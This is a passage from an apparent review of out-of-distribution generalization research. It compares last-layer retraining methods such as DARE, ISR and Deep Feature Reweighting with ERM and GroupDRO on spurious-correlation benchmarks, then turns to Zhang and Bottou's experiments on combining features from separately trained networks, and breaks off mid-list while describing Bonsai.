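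| Last layer | Office-Home | PACS | VLCS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0% | 83.9% | 77.9% | 40.1% |
| Reweighted ERM | 67.0% | 84.0% | 78.1% | 41.9% |
| IRM | 67.0% | 84.1% | 77.6% | 42.0% |
| GroupDRO | 67.3% | 84.1% | 78.1% | 40.2% |
| DARE | 69.2% | 84.9% | 77.7% | 42.4% |

DARE's clearest success is on Office-Home, where it scores 64.7% to ERM's 61.4% on art, 55.4% to 52.1% on clip art, 77.5% to 74.6% on product pictures and 79.2% to 75.8% on photographs.

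DARE's results are less favourable on the other datasets. On PACS, it gains between 1.0 and 1.8 points on three domains and roughly ties on photographs (96.6% against 96.7%). On VLCS, it gains 2.4 points on SUN09 but loses 3.6 on LabelMe, where ERM is the best of the five methods at 66.1%. The LabelMe result is an exception to the abstract's claim that DARE consistently does as well as earlier methods or better. A poor guess of the whitening matrix doesn't explain the loss, because the guess was much better for LabelMe than for PACS sketches, where DARE gained.

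Part of DARE's advantage comes from giving each domain equal weight in its objective, rather than from whitening. DARE beats reweighted ERM by 2.2 points on Office-Home, 0.9 on PACS and 0.4 on DomainNet, but trails it by 0.4 on VLCS. Most of DARE's improvement over plain ERM on DomainNet therefore comes from giving small domains more weight.

Reweighting also seems to explain why IRM does better here than in DomainBed. With frozen features, IRM beats ERM on 13 of the 18 target domains, and GroupDRO beats ERM on 12. In DomainBed, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained whole networks, both methods were 5 to 10 points behind ERM on some DomainNet domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that when these methods help, they probably do so by learning a better linear classifier. But IRM's accuracy fell as the researchers strengthened its penalty, so they credit most of its gain to reweighting.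 The difference between the frozen-feature and DomainBed results suggests that training a whole network with IRM or GroupDRO can damage the features or make optimisation harder.

### Good information that source data do not select

DARE's best average gain, about 3 points on Office-Home, is a fifth to a third of the oracle probe's gain. The gap could mean that DARE uses the source data poorly, or that the source data don't contain enough information to choose the right last layer. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Weight averaging, which also changes the features, gained about twice as much as DARE on Office-Home.

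*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) gives a cleaner measurement on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A last layer fitted on the ordinary training data had a worst-group accuracy of 79.4%. On the same frozen features, a last layer fitted on held-out data from the shifted distribution reached 93.9%. The features already contained the information needed to gain those 14.5 points, but an ordinary fit to the training data did not use it.

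No fitting rule can solve this problem in general. Jiang and Veitch (2022) point out in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* that for any predictor one can construct a domain where it does badly. Their method splits the predictor into a part shared by all domains and a correction specific to each one. Learning the correction for a new domain takes a few labelled examples from it. If real domains need such corrections, some of the oracle probe's gain comes from them, and no source-only classifier could match it. This limit may partly explain Zhang and colleagues' poor source-only results on an unseen hospital.

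Data from the source domains can sometimes show which features to avoid. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) propose checking whether a classifier is calibrated in every source domain, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. On ColoredMNIST, a classifier that uses only colour would have 85% confidence but be right 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other, whereas one that uses only shape would have 75% confidence and be right 75% of the time in both. Calibration alone is not enough, because a classifier that always predicts the overall frequency of a class can also be perfectly calibrated. For a linear model with Gaussian features, they prove that a classifier calibrated in every source ignores all spurious features if there are more than twice as many sources as spurious dimensions, so the guarantee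 needs at least three sources even for one spurious dimension.

### Later attempts to narrow the gap

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use differences between source domains to find spurious directions in the features and remove them. One version of the method, ISR-Mean, has three steps:

1. Compute the mean feature vector of one class in each source domain.
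2. Find the directions in which these means differ, and discard them.
3. Fit an ordinary linear classifier on what is left.

The other version, ISR-Cov, compares the class's covariance in two domains and discards the directions in which it changes. In a linear model with Gaussian features and unlimited data, ISR-Mean needs one more domain than there are spurious dimensions, while ISR-Cov needs only two. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) extends ISR-Mean to use all k classes, which cuts the required number of domains to about d/k + 1 for d spurious dimensions. If the model's assumptions held, three source domains could handle up to 14 spurious dimensions with the 7 classes of PACS, and up to 130 with the 65 classes of Office-Home.

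Wang and colleagues replaced only the last layer of trained ERM networks. The worst-group accuracies below compare these networks with networks that had every layer trained by GroupDRO. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare, and the task is to predict hair colour. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words are the spurious feature.

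| Dataset | ERM | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov | Whole network trained by GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% | 88.2% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 78.4% |

ISR-Cov closes between two thirds and four fifths of the gap to GroupDRO without changing the features, which is strong evidence that the ERM last layer uses its features badly on these datasets. But the method needs a domain label for every training example, and here the "domains" are the values of the spurious feature, such as water or land background. The labels therefore identify the feature to ignore, unlike the domain labels in PACS or Office-Home. Every test group also occurs in training, though some are rare. For example, 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images show a waterbird on land. Wang and colleagues also stopped training each network when its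 worst-group validation accuracy was highest, so group labels influenced the features too.

Uselis and Oh instead fit the linear classifier on an earlier layer, using only the original training data. This raises worst-group accuracy from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds and from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA. On four variants of ImageNet with unusual images or styles, the average gains are only about 0.3 to 2 points. They use labelled validation data from the shifted distribution to choose the layer, so the method isn't fully source-only. Still, the Waterbirds results show that the choice of layer affects how well a classifier fitted on source data picks out the right information. When the classifier is fitted on shifted data, the last hidden layer and the one before it score almost the same (93.9% and 94.0%). When it is fitted on source data alone, the earlier one is 7.3 points ahead. One likely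 reason is that the last hidden layer moves unusual test images further from the training images of the same group, so a classifier fitted on the training images transfers less well to them.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, freeze the features and fit a separate classifier for each source domain. They combine the classifiers, giving more weight to those from sources whose image style resembles the target's. This requires target images but not their labels. Their features come from a network trained with several extra objectives, including one that suppresses information about the domain, so the comparison with ERM doesn't isolate the effect of the last layer.

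On FMoW, a set of satellite images, ERM scores 46.7%, the combined classifiers with equal weights 49.7%, and the version weighted by style 50.2%, so nearly all of the gain is available without target images. On iWildCam, a set of wild-animal photographs from many camera locations, the scores are 42.3%, 44.4% and 61.7% respectively. The unlabelled target images make a large difference here, perhaps because they help to identify which of the 64 source locations a new camera resembles. The gain is probably concentrated in common species, since the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, barely changes when averaged equally over species (11.2% for ERM and 11.6% for the version weighted by style).

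## Refitting the last layer on a small balanced dataset

The subspace method of Wang and colleagues uses group labels to find directions that the last layer should ignore. A simpler way to use these labels is to retrain the last layer on a small balanced dataset. The standard version of this is Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022, independently of the oracle experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues.

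### How Deep Feature Reweighting works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary training data. This step needs no group labels.
2. Freeze the features and compute them for a held-out dataset that has group labels. Rescale each feature to mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group, and draw equally many at random from each of the other groups.
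4. Fit a logistic regression to this balanced sample.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different samples, and average the resulting weights.

For two classes, coded as y = +1 and y = −1, step 4 looks for the weights w that minimise

(1/n) Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i w·Φ(x_i))) + λ Σ_j |w_j|

The second term is a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. It matters because the balanced sample for Waterbirds has only about 500 images, while the network has 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy falls from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging three fits also helps, raising the CelebA figure from about 85% for a single fit to 88.6%.

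The sample is larger for MultiNLI, where the smallest of the six groups has 613 held-out examples, so each fit uses 3,678 sentence pairs. Those 613 are less than 1% of the 82,462 held-out examples. A text search can find them easily when the spurious feature is a negation word. If a person had to inspect each example, that would take most of the effort the method requires.

The table compares DFR with ERM and with whole networks trained by GroupDRO. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. The last two columns give average accuracy, with the groups weighted as in the training data.

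| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | GroupDRO, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR raises worst-group accuracy by 9 to 41 points, and the result either matches GroupDRO's to within 3 points or exceeds it. DFR needs group labels only for the held-out data, whereas GroupDRO needs them for every training example. However, DFR fits weights to the held-out data, which GroupDRO uses only to choose its settings. DFR also lowers average accuracy by 1 to 5 points, which is expected because a shortcut that is right 95% of the time is useful on data that resemble the training set.

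A further experiment on Waterbirds suggests why so simple a method works. Kirichenko and colleagues took an ERM network with a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% and tested it on the same birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. They also found that the network's score for a full picture is roughly the sum of its score for the bird alone and its score for the background alone:

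score(bird, background) ≈ score(bird) + score

If the two contributions simply add up, a new last layer can shrink the second and leave the first alone.

### Which data the refit needs

The balanced examples should not be ones that the network has already trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew them from the training set, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% on CelebA instead of 88.3%, and 58.0% on CivilComments instead of 70.1%. They then removed the minority groups from the ERM stage and used them only for the refit. Except on MultiNLI, the ERM networks did much worse, as one would expect. The refitted ones nevertheless did better than before on three of the datasets and about equally well on Waterbirds:

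| Dataset | ERM without minority groups | After the refit | Refit when ERM had also seen the minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9% | 89.9% | 90.2% |
| CelebA | 21.7% | 89.0% | 80.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 73.0% | 71.5% |
| CivilComments | 8.4% | 66.5% | 58.0% |

On CelebA, a network trained on no blond men had more useful features for the refit than one trained on a few. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that once a network has trained on its few minority examples, their features no longer resemble those of new examples from the same group, so a last layer fitted on the old examples transfers badly. The CelebA result is among the most favourable in the literature to the view that ERM learns good enough features, because the network learned to represent hair colour well enough for blond men without training on any.

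The refitting data must also be better balanced than the training set; without this, Hill and colleagues found no gain over ERM. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the ERM stage and the refit, while keeping the amount of data constant. Worst-group accuracy after the refit was close to that of a whole network trained by ERM at the same ratio as the refit. The correlation between the two was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but it was weaker on MultiNLI (0.74 to 0.87) and varied widely on CelebA (0.35 to 0.93). If the ratio in the refit largely determines the result, the ratio during feature training must matter little. That supports the view that ERM learns similar features from balanced and unbalanced data, and that imbalance lowers worst-group accuracy through its effect on the last layer.

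Hill and colleagues had started from a different idea, neural collapse, but they did not observe it on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. In neural collapse, the features of all training examples in a class can shrink towards the class average late in training, and the majority group dominates that average. Held-out examples are not affected, so refitting on them might have helped whether or not they were balanced.

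Their result also explains methods that appear to work without group labels. For example, automatic feature reweighting refits the last layer on unbalanced held-out data but weights each example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the ERM network assigns to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.2 counts about twenty times as much as one with p = 0.95. Minority examples tend to have low p, so the weighting balances the groups without anyone having to identify them.

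Exact balance is not always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. The balancing method also matters. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3% worst-group accuracy by discarding surplus majority examples, but 67.7% by keeping all the data and sampling the small groups more often. The two fits also used different optimisers, but Hill and colleagues likewise found that discarding worked better on CelebA.

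Uselis and Oh refitted the last layer on the original, unbalanced training data and still got higher worst-group accuracy than the original network on all three datasets with minority groups, which doesn't fit this account. They don't explain the gain, but they chose their settings on validation data from the shifted distribution, which may have been enough to favour a less biased last layer.

### Does GroupDRO learn better features?

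Balanced retraining can also be used to compare the features that different training methods learn. If GroupDRO beats ERM because it learns better features, it should still do better when both networks get a new last layer fitted on the same balanced data. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, ran this comparison on the four datasets above, a set of satellite images and a set of chest X-rays.

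On Waterbirds, the refit raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while GroupDRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across all the datasets, neither GroupDRO nor two simpler reweighting methods gained more than 1 to 2 points over ERM once every network had a new last layer. The refit did not improve the best GroupDRO networks, except on the satellite images, where the held-out pictures are more recent than the training ones. GroupDRO networks that had trained for too long did poorly, but refitting the last layer fixed this. These results suggest that GroupDRO mostly finds a better last layer for features that ERM also learns.

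However, Waterbirds is an easy test of this. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds already reaches 88.2% after the refit, against 92.9% with ERM fine-tuning. Methods that start from this network can therefore gain fewer than five points by learning better features, so a tie between ERM and GroupDRO is weak evidence that they learn equally good features. Izmailov and colleagues themselves advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning. CelebA is more informative. Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.1% on it with the ImageNet features and 88.3% after fine-tuning, so training on the task clearly improved the features, and ERM improved them about as much as GroupDRO did.

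Architecture and pretraining mattered much more than the training method. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of the satellite image and X-ray datasets. The best was a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet. After ERM and a refit, its worst-group accuracy was 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from random weights, the refit raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, which is probably too few to learn what a bird looks like. On CelebA, which is far larger, the same network without pretraining still reached 85.0%.

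Even the 97.2% is due in large part to overlap between datasets. ImageNet-22k includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, and a large ConvNeXt pretrained on it scores 94% after refitting the last layer, with no other training on Waterbirds.

In the same experiments, networks with higher average accuracy on data like the training set tended to have better features. On every dataset but the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after the refit rose almost linearly with average accuracy. The networks also differed in size and pretraining, so we can't conclude from the correlation that tuning a single network for accuracy would improve its features. A developer without group labels could still reasonably use average accuracy to choose between networks.

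Worst-group accuracy before the refit is a much poorer guide to the quality of the features. With one choice of settings, Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM network scored 24.1% on Waterbirds before the refit and 88.0% after it. On CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues found that training without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the refit and the highest after it. Someone who looked only at the original networks would have wrongly concluded that weight decay improves the features, when it helped only the last layer.

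The X-ray task is to detect a collapsed lung, and most of the positive images show a chest drain, which is part of the treatment. The X-rays are also the exception in that refitting the last layer often brought no improvement. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the ERM last layer already weights the features correctly in this case.

### A test on skin lesions

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried DFR on another medical task, telling malignant from benign skin lesions. Their dataset, ISIC Skin, has 17,881 benign and 2,513 malignant images. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. A network could therefore learn that a patch means a benign lesion.

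Since the data contain no malignant lesion with a patch, Le and colleagues made some by pasting patches into 60 malignant images for the refit and 479 for the test. The balanced set had 240 images, 60 per group. They trained a ResNet-50 with five random seeds and obtained these average accuracies:

| Group | ERM | After the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
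| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| All test images | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Le and colleagues report this as a rise in worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, because they follow the group that was worst under ERM. After the refit, the worst group is benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%, so the gain by the usual definition is 13 points rather than 21. The change may still be worthwhile for a screening tool, since it misses far fewer cancers, though it raises more false alarms.

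The ERM column shows little sign that the network treated patches as evidence against cancer. The training, refit and test sets together contain exactly 479 more malignant images than the 2,513 originals, so the patched test images appear to be copies of the unpatched ones. The network scored 64.4% without a patch and 65.0% with one, on apparently the same lesions. A simpler explanation for its weakness on cancer is that only 12% of the training images are malignant. The balanced set raises that share to 50%, which on its own would push predictions towards "malignant" and produce much of the change in the table.

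Patches seem to affect the refitted classifier. A last layer that ignored them would score about the same on both versions of the malignant lesions, but the refitted layer scores 85.8% on one and 98.6% on the other. The pasting may be responsible. In the balanced set, every patch on a malignant image was pasted in and every patch on a benign image is real, so any visible trace of pasting predicts cancer perfectly. If so, the balanced data replaced one shortcut with another, which is a risk whenever missing groups are constructed artificially.

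Le and colleagues base their own criticism on the features that the new last layer uses. The penalty set 96% of the weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds, leaving about 80 and 720 of the 2,048 features. They then drew activation maps, which show the parts of an image that a feature responds to, and found three types of feature. Some responded to patches or image edges, and the refit had given zero weight to examples of this type. Others responded only to the lesion, even when a patch was present. A third type responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one, and the refit kept some of these. They conclude that DFR improves worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

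They caution that the result may not extend to other datasets and that activation maps may be inaccurate. The argument also has a gap, because the last layer can combine features that mix lesion and patch into a prediction that depends only on the lesion. Suppose one feature is h1 = c + s, where c comes from the lesion and s from the patch, and another is h2 = s. A last layer with weights 1 and −1 computes h1 − h2 = c, so the patch has no effect. A fit on 240 images with a strong penalty might not find this combination, because the penalty favours using few features. To find out how much a prediction depends on the spurious part of an image, one has to change that part and measure how much the prediction changes.

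### Features that mix two parts of an image

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, did this with composite images that join a handwritten digit to a small photograph. The photograph determines the label, and the digit is correlated with it. They replaced the photograph with another one and measured how much the network's output changed (E_core), then did the same with the digit (E_spu). Their score is the average over images of

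E_core / (E_core + E_spu)

A network trained on data without the correlation scored 95.6%, which is a realistic ceiling. ERM on correlated data scored 69.9%, and DFR raised this to 81.6%. So the refit removed a little under half of the excess reliance on the digit. This confirms for this dataset what Le and colleagues suspected about the one they used.

Chew and Wang trace the rest to average pooling, the step with which most convolutional networks produce their final features. Before this step, each feature is a map with one value per image position. The network then averages over all positions p:

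h_j = (1/P) Σ_p A_j(p)

They found that the same map often responds to the digit in one place and to the photograph in another. The response at any single position depends almost entirely on one of the two, but averaging over positions mixes them. They therefore replaced the plain average with a weighted one, whose weights depend on the image, and trained these weights together with the last layer on the balanced data. This raised the score to 95.2%, almost the ceiling. Retraining the last convolutional layer instead, which involves many more parameters, gave only 85.7%.

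The gains in accuracy are smaller. On six image datasets, the weighted average beat DFR by 1.2 to 4.0 points on minority examples, which in each case was less than DFR's gain over ERM. It made no difference on coloured digits, as expected when shape and colour occupy the same pixels.

The ERM network had computed nearly everything needed to ignore the digit, but a linear classifier could no longer recover part of that information from the last hidden layer. Under the definition of "features" used in this debate, that part counts as missing.

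### What earlier layers keep

If pooling can lose information, so can other late steps in the network. The advantage that Uselis and Oh found for earlier layers on Waterbirds and CelebA, described above, came from classifiers fitted on source data alone. Their comparison with plenty of labelled data from the shifted distribution is a fairer test of what each layer contains. In that setting, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the last hidden layer by these margins:

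| Dataset | Shift | Advantage of the best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Colour changes its relation to the label | 16.8 points |
| MultiCelebA | Several spurious attributes at once | 6.3 points |
| CIFAR-10C | Noise and other image corruptions | 6.3 points |
| CIFAR-100C | The same, with 100 classes | 1.6 points |

For vision transformers, the differences were between −0.2 and +1.3 points on the three of these datasets for which Uselis and Oh give a figure. On Waterbirds, the last two hidden layers of a ResNet did equally well. So the last hidden layer loses a lot of information in some convolutional networks and almost none in others. The figure for coloured digits is harder to interpret because it comes from a target-only probe. If colour still predicts the label in the target data, an earlier layer could do better by encoding colour, as well as shape, more clearly.

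Earlier layers have a further advantage when labels are scarce. With 3% or less of the labelled data, they outperformed the last hidden layer by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. So on Waterbirds, the last hidden layer contains as much usable information as the one before it, but the classifier needs more examples to extract it.

To explain this, Uselis and Oh measured how far each layer moves new examples away from the training examples of the same group. Let d(train, test) be the average squared distance between training and test examples, and d(train, train) the average among training examples. Their score is

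|1 − d(train, test) / d(train, train)|

The score is zero when new examples lie as close to the training examples as those lie to each other. For minority groups in CelebA and MultiCelebA, it was low in earlier layers and rose sharply in the last hidden layer. It changed less for majority groups. This is consistent with the mismatch that Kirichenko and colleagues found when they reused training data for the refit, and it suggests that the last part of the network treats the few minority training examples as special cases. Earlier layers preserve the similarity between those examples and new ones of the same kind.

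Kirichenko and colleagues also tried retraining more of the network on the balanced data, and it did not help. Retraining the last two layers gave 93.1% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA, about the same as retraining the last layer alone. Retraining the last block of layers gave 90.7% and 83.0%, and retraining everything from scratch gave 35.6% and 77.8%. A few hundred images are enough to fit a linear classifier on an earlier layer, but far too few to learn new features.

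### When the shortcut is too good

Balanced retraining depends on the network having learned the core feature at all, and a nearly perfect shortcut gives it little reason to. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the strength of the shortcut on coloured digits with five classes, where a network trained without any link between colour and label has a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%:

| Training examples in which colour matches the class | ERM | After the refit |
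|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

Up to 95%, the refit recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. Beyond that it falls well short, although 77.3% is still surprisingly high for a network that didn't need to use shape during training.

Some of that score may come from features the network would have learned anyway that happen to be useful for shape. Kirichenko and colleagues checked for this on composite images whose top half shows a 0 or a 1 and whose bottom half shows one of a pair that is harder to tell apart: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. As a control, they trained a network on the top half alone and then fitted a balanced last layer to predict the bottom half. It still scored 92.5% on the digits and 92.1% on the clothes, but only 61.4% on the vehicles, where guessing gives 50%.

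When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the ordinary ERM network beat this control on all three tasks, so it had learned something specific about the bottom half. When the match was perfect, it beat the control only on the digits (99% against 92%). For clothes and vehicles, it had apparently learned nothing more about the bottom half than any network trained on the top digits would. The clothes result is a warning for this whole line of research, because even a balanced score above 90% was not evidence that the network had learned the core feature.

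Refitting the last layer has similar limits in large networks trained on natural images. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, whereas people go by shape. On pictures in which the two conflict, a ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4% of its decisions. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its last layer on a version of ImageNet with the textures replaced, that share rose to 34.0%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained from scratch on the altered images followed shape 81.4% of the time. Refitting therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between the original network and the one trained from scratch, and closing the rest seems to require different features.

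Izmailov and colleagues left open whether any training method can give a fixed architecture clearly better features than ERM. Chew and Wang have since found one case where this seems possible. On a dataset of four animal classes with misleading backgrounds, they trained a network with spectral decoupling, a loss designed to improve features when spurious correlations are present. Both DFR and Chew and Wang's own method scored higher with these features than with ERM features.

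## Comparing ERM features with deliberately richer ones

Chew and Wang's gain from spectral decoupling is one case in which another training method produced better features than ERM. A more general test is to add features to those of an ERM network and see whether they help. If one run of ERM already learned every useful feature, adding those from a second run would not help on new data. Zhang and Bottou (2023) formalised and tested this idea in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*.

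### When one representation adds nothing to another

Let P be a distribution of inputs x and labels y, and let Φ be a set of features. The lowest loss that a last layer can reach with these features is

C*_P(Φ) = min_w E_P[ ℓ(w·Φ(x), y) ]

where ℓ is a convex loss, such as the logistic loss. Extra features can never raise this value, because the last layer can give them zero weight. Zhang and Bottou therefore say that Φ1 contains information that Φ2 lacks if adding Φ1 to Φ2 lowers the best loss. Two representations carry equivalent information if neither adds anything to the other:

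C*_P(Φ1) = C*_P(Φ1 ∪ Φ2) = C*_P(Φ2)

Two features that are each right 80% of the time can have the same best loss when used alone, and still do better together if they make their errors on different examples.

Suppose that two training runs both find features with the lowest possible loss on P. Combining the two sets of features can't lower the loss further, so the two sets carry equivalent information. Averaging the predictions of their classifiers doesn't help either. An ideal run of ERM thus leaves out nothing that would improve predictions on its training distribution.

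This equivalence need not hold under a new distribution Q. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and two features h1 and h2 both always equal the label under P. The lowest possible squared loss is then 0 with h1, h2 or both, so the two features are equivalent. Under Q, h1 still equals the label, but h2 is a coin flip, so the lowest possible loss is 0 with h1 and 1 with h2. If a network had learned only h2 and fit P optimally, learning h1 as well would not have lowered its training loss.

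The argument applies only to features that are redundant on the training data, and shape is not redundant in ColoredMNIST. On the pooled source data, the best logistic loss is 0.42 with colour alone and 0.35 with colour and shape, although the accuracy is 85% either way. A network that fully minimised its expected loss would therefore have to encode shape. If a real network encodes shape badly, the cause must be something other than redundancy, such as too little training or too few examples.

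### Networks that differ only in their random seed

To see how much separate runs differ in practice, Zhang and Bottou trained ten ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the initial weights and the order of the training images. They froze the networks, joined their last hidden layers end to end, and fitted a separate linear classifier on the combined features for each of iNaturalist (photographs of thousands of species), CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 100 and 10 classes). This is a target-only probe with an added difficulty, since the target has different classes from the training data.

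For comparison, they also trained a network four times as wide, and a network made of four ResNet-50 branches that they trained jointly as a single model. The accuracies are:

| Network | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% | 90.6% |
| One network, four times as wide | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% | 92.1% |
| Four branches trained jointly | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% | 90.6% |
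| Four networks trained separately | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 93.1% |
| Ten networks trained separately | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% | 93.8% |

The wide network and the ten separate ones are equally good on ImageNet, but the ten separate ones are 11 points better on iNaturalist. Size can't explain this, because the wide network has 375 million parameters and the ten small ones have 235 million in total. The number of features can't explain it either. Four branches provide 8,192 features whether they are trained jointly or separately, yet separate training is 4.7 points better on iNaturalist.

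Measuring the gains in percentage points of accuracy overstates the contrast between old and new data, since there was more room for improvement on iNaturalist. The gains on new data are still clearly larger when measured as a share of errors removed. Going from one network to ten removes 11% of the errors on ImageNet, compared with 19% on iNaturalist, 24% on CIFAR-100 and 34% on CIFAR-10.

Joint training did badly because one branch learned nearly all the useful features. A linear classifier on that branch alone reached 74.3% on ImageNet, while classifiers on the other three reached 9.3%, 1.0% and 0.4%. This is probably because the gradient shrinks as predictions improve, so once one branch classifies the training images well, the others receive little gradient to learn from.

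Extra seeds help more than one kind of network. Using ten of the deeper ResNet-152s instead of one raised iNaturalist accuracy from 39.7% to 52.7%. Five ResNet-50s trained with SwAV, which learns from unlabelled images, reached 49.1%, compared with 48.1% for a single network with five times their combined number of parameters.

A single run doesn't always learn poorer features than several runs do. Zhang and Bottou trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with SimSiam, another method that needs no labels, and probed them on CIFAR-100. Four branches trained jointly scored 64.4%, slightly more than the 63.1% of four separate networks. With two branches, separate training was ahead again, by 59.4% to 55.7%.

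A gain from extra seeds also doesn't prove that each run learns different kinds of features. Suppose run i computes h_i = c + e_i, where c is a useful quantity shared by every run and e_i is an error specific to that run. If the errors are independent, a last layer that averages ten runs cuts the variance of the error to a tenth. Every run has learned c, but the combination has a lower best loss and, under the definition above, contains new information. This distinction matters for identifying what ERM fails to learn, even if it doesn't matter to someone who only wants higher accuracy.

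### Are features found and then dropped?

Zhang and Bottou argue that training discards redundant features. A feature that duplicates others doesn't lower the training loss, so further updates may remove it. Weight decay makes this worse by shrinking any weights that the loss doesn't maintain.

They tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Weight decay raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%, but lowered the accuracy of a linear probe for CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and probed on CIFAR-10, weight decay lowered the probe's accuracy by only 3 points, from 78.9% to 75.9%. Perhaps a network that has to separate 100 classes needs so many features that fewer are redundant. The result agrees with what Izmailov and colleagues found about weight decay on CelebA.

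Zhang and Bottou also looked for lost features within a single training run. They trained a ResNet-18 with an unusually large step size, saved five snapshots, and joined the snapshots' features. They tested these features on tasks with five new classes and only one labelled example of each. On photographs of birds, the best single snapshot scored 59.7% and the five together scored 72.6%. On miniImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, the scores were 52.8% and 61.9%. They conclude that a network learns diverse features during training but loses them instead of accumulating them.

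A single ResNet-18 trained to reproduce the outputs of all five snapshots scored 68.4% on the birds and 59.9% on miniImageNet. This suggests that a network of the original size can hold most of what the five snapshots learned, so limited capacity was not the main obstacle.

But part of the gain may come from reducing noise, because large steps keep the weights fluctuating and combining snapshots averages the fluctuations out. An ordinary run scored 63.4% on the birds, above the best snapshot, which suggests that the large step size lowered the snapshots' accuracy and that combining them recovered the loss. The five snapshots combined still score 9 points higher than the ordinary run.

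Fine-tuning gives further evidence that a single run reduces richness. When Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned the ten joined ResNet-50s on iNaturalist as one network, accuracy was 64.4%, almost the same as a single ResNet-50 (64.2%). When they fine-tuned the ten separately and then joined the features, it was 69.1%. That is 4.9 points better than one network, compared with 11.7 points for frozen features, so fine-tuning on the target evidently makes up for much of what a single network's features lacked.

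### Two algorithms that force new features

Changing the seed leaves it to chance whether a new run learns anything new. Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a more deliberate method in 2022, in the paper that called ERM features "not rich enough". Their algorithm, Bonsai, looks for the mixture of training examples on which the current features do worst, even with the best possible last layer:

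max_λ min_w Σ_i λ_i C_i(Φ, w)

Here C_i is the average loss on subset i of the training data, and the weights λ_i are non-negative and sum to 1. If a network with other features has a lower loss on this worst mixture, it must have learned something that Φ lacks. The practical version works as follows:

1. Train a network by ERM on the pooled source data, and stop before it overfits.
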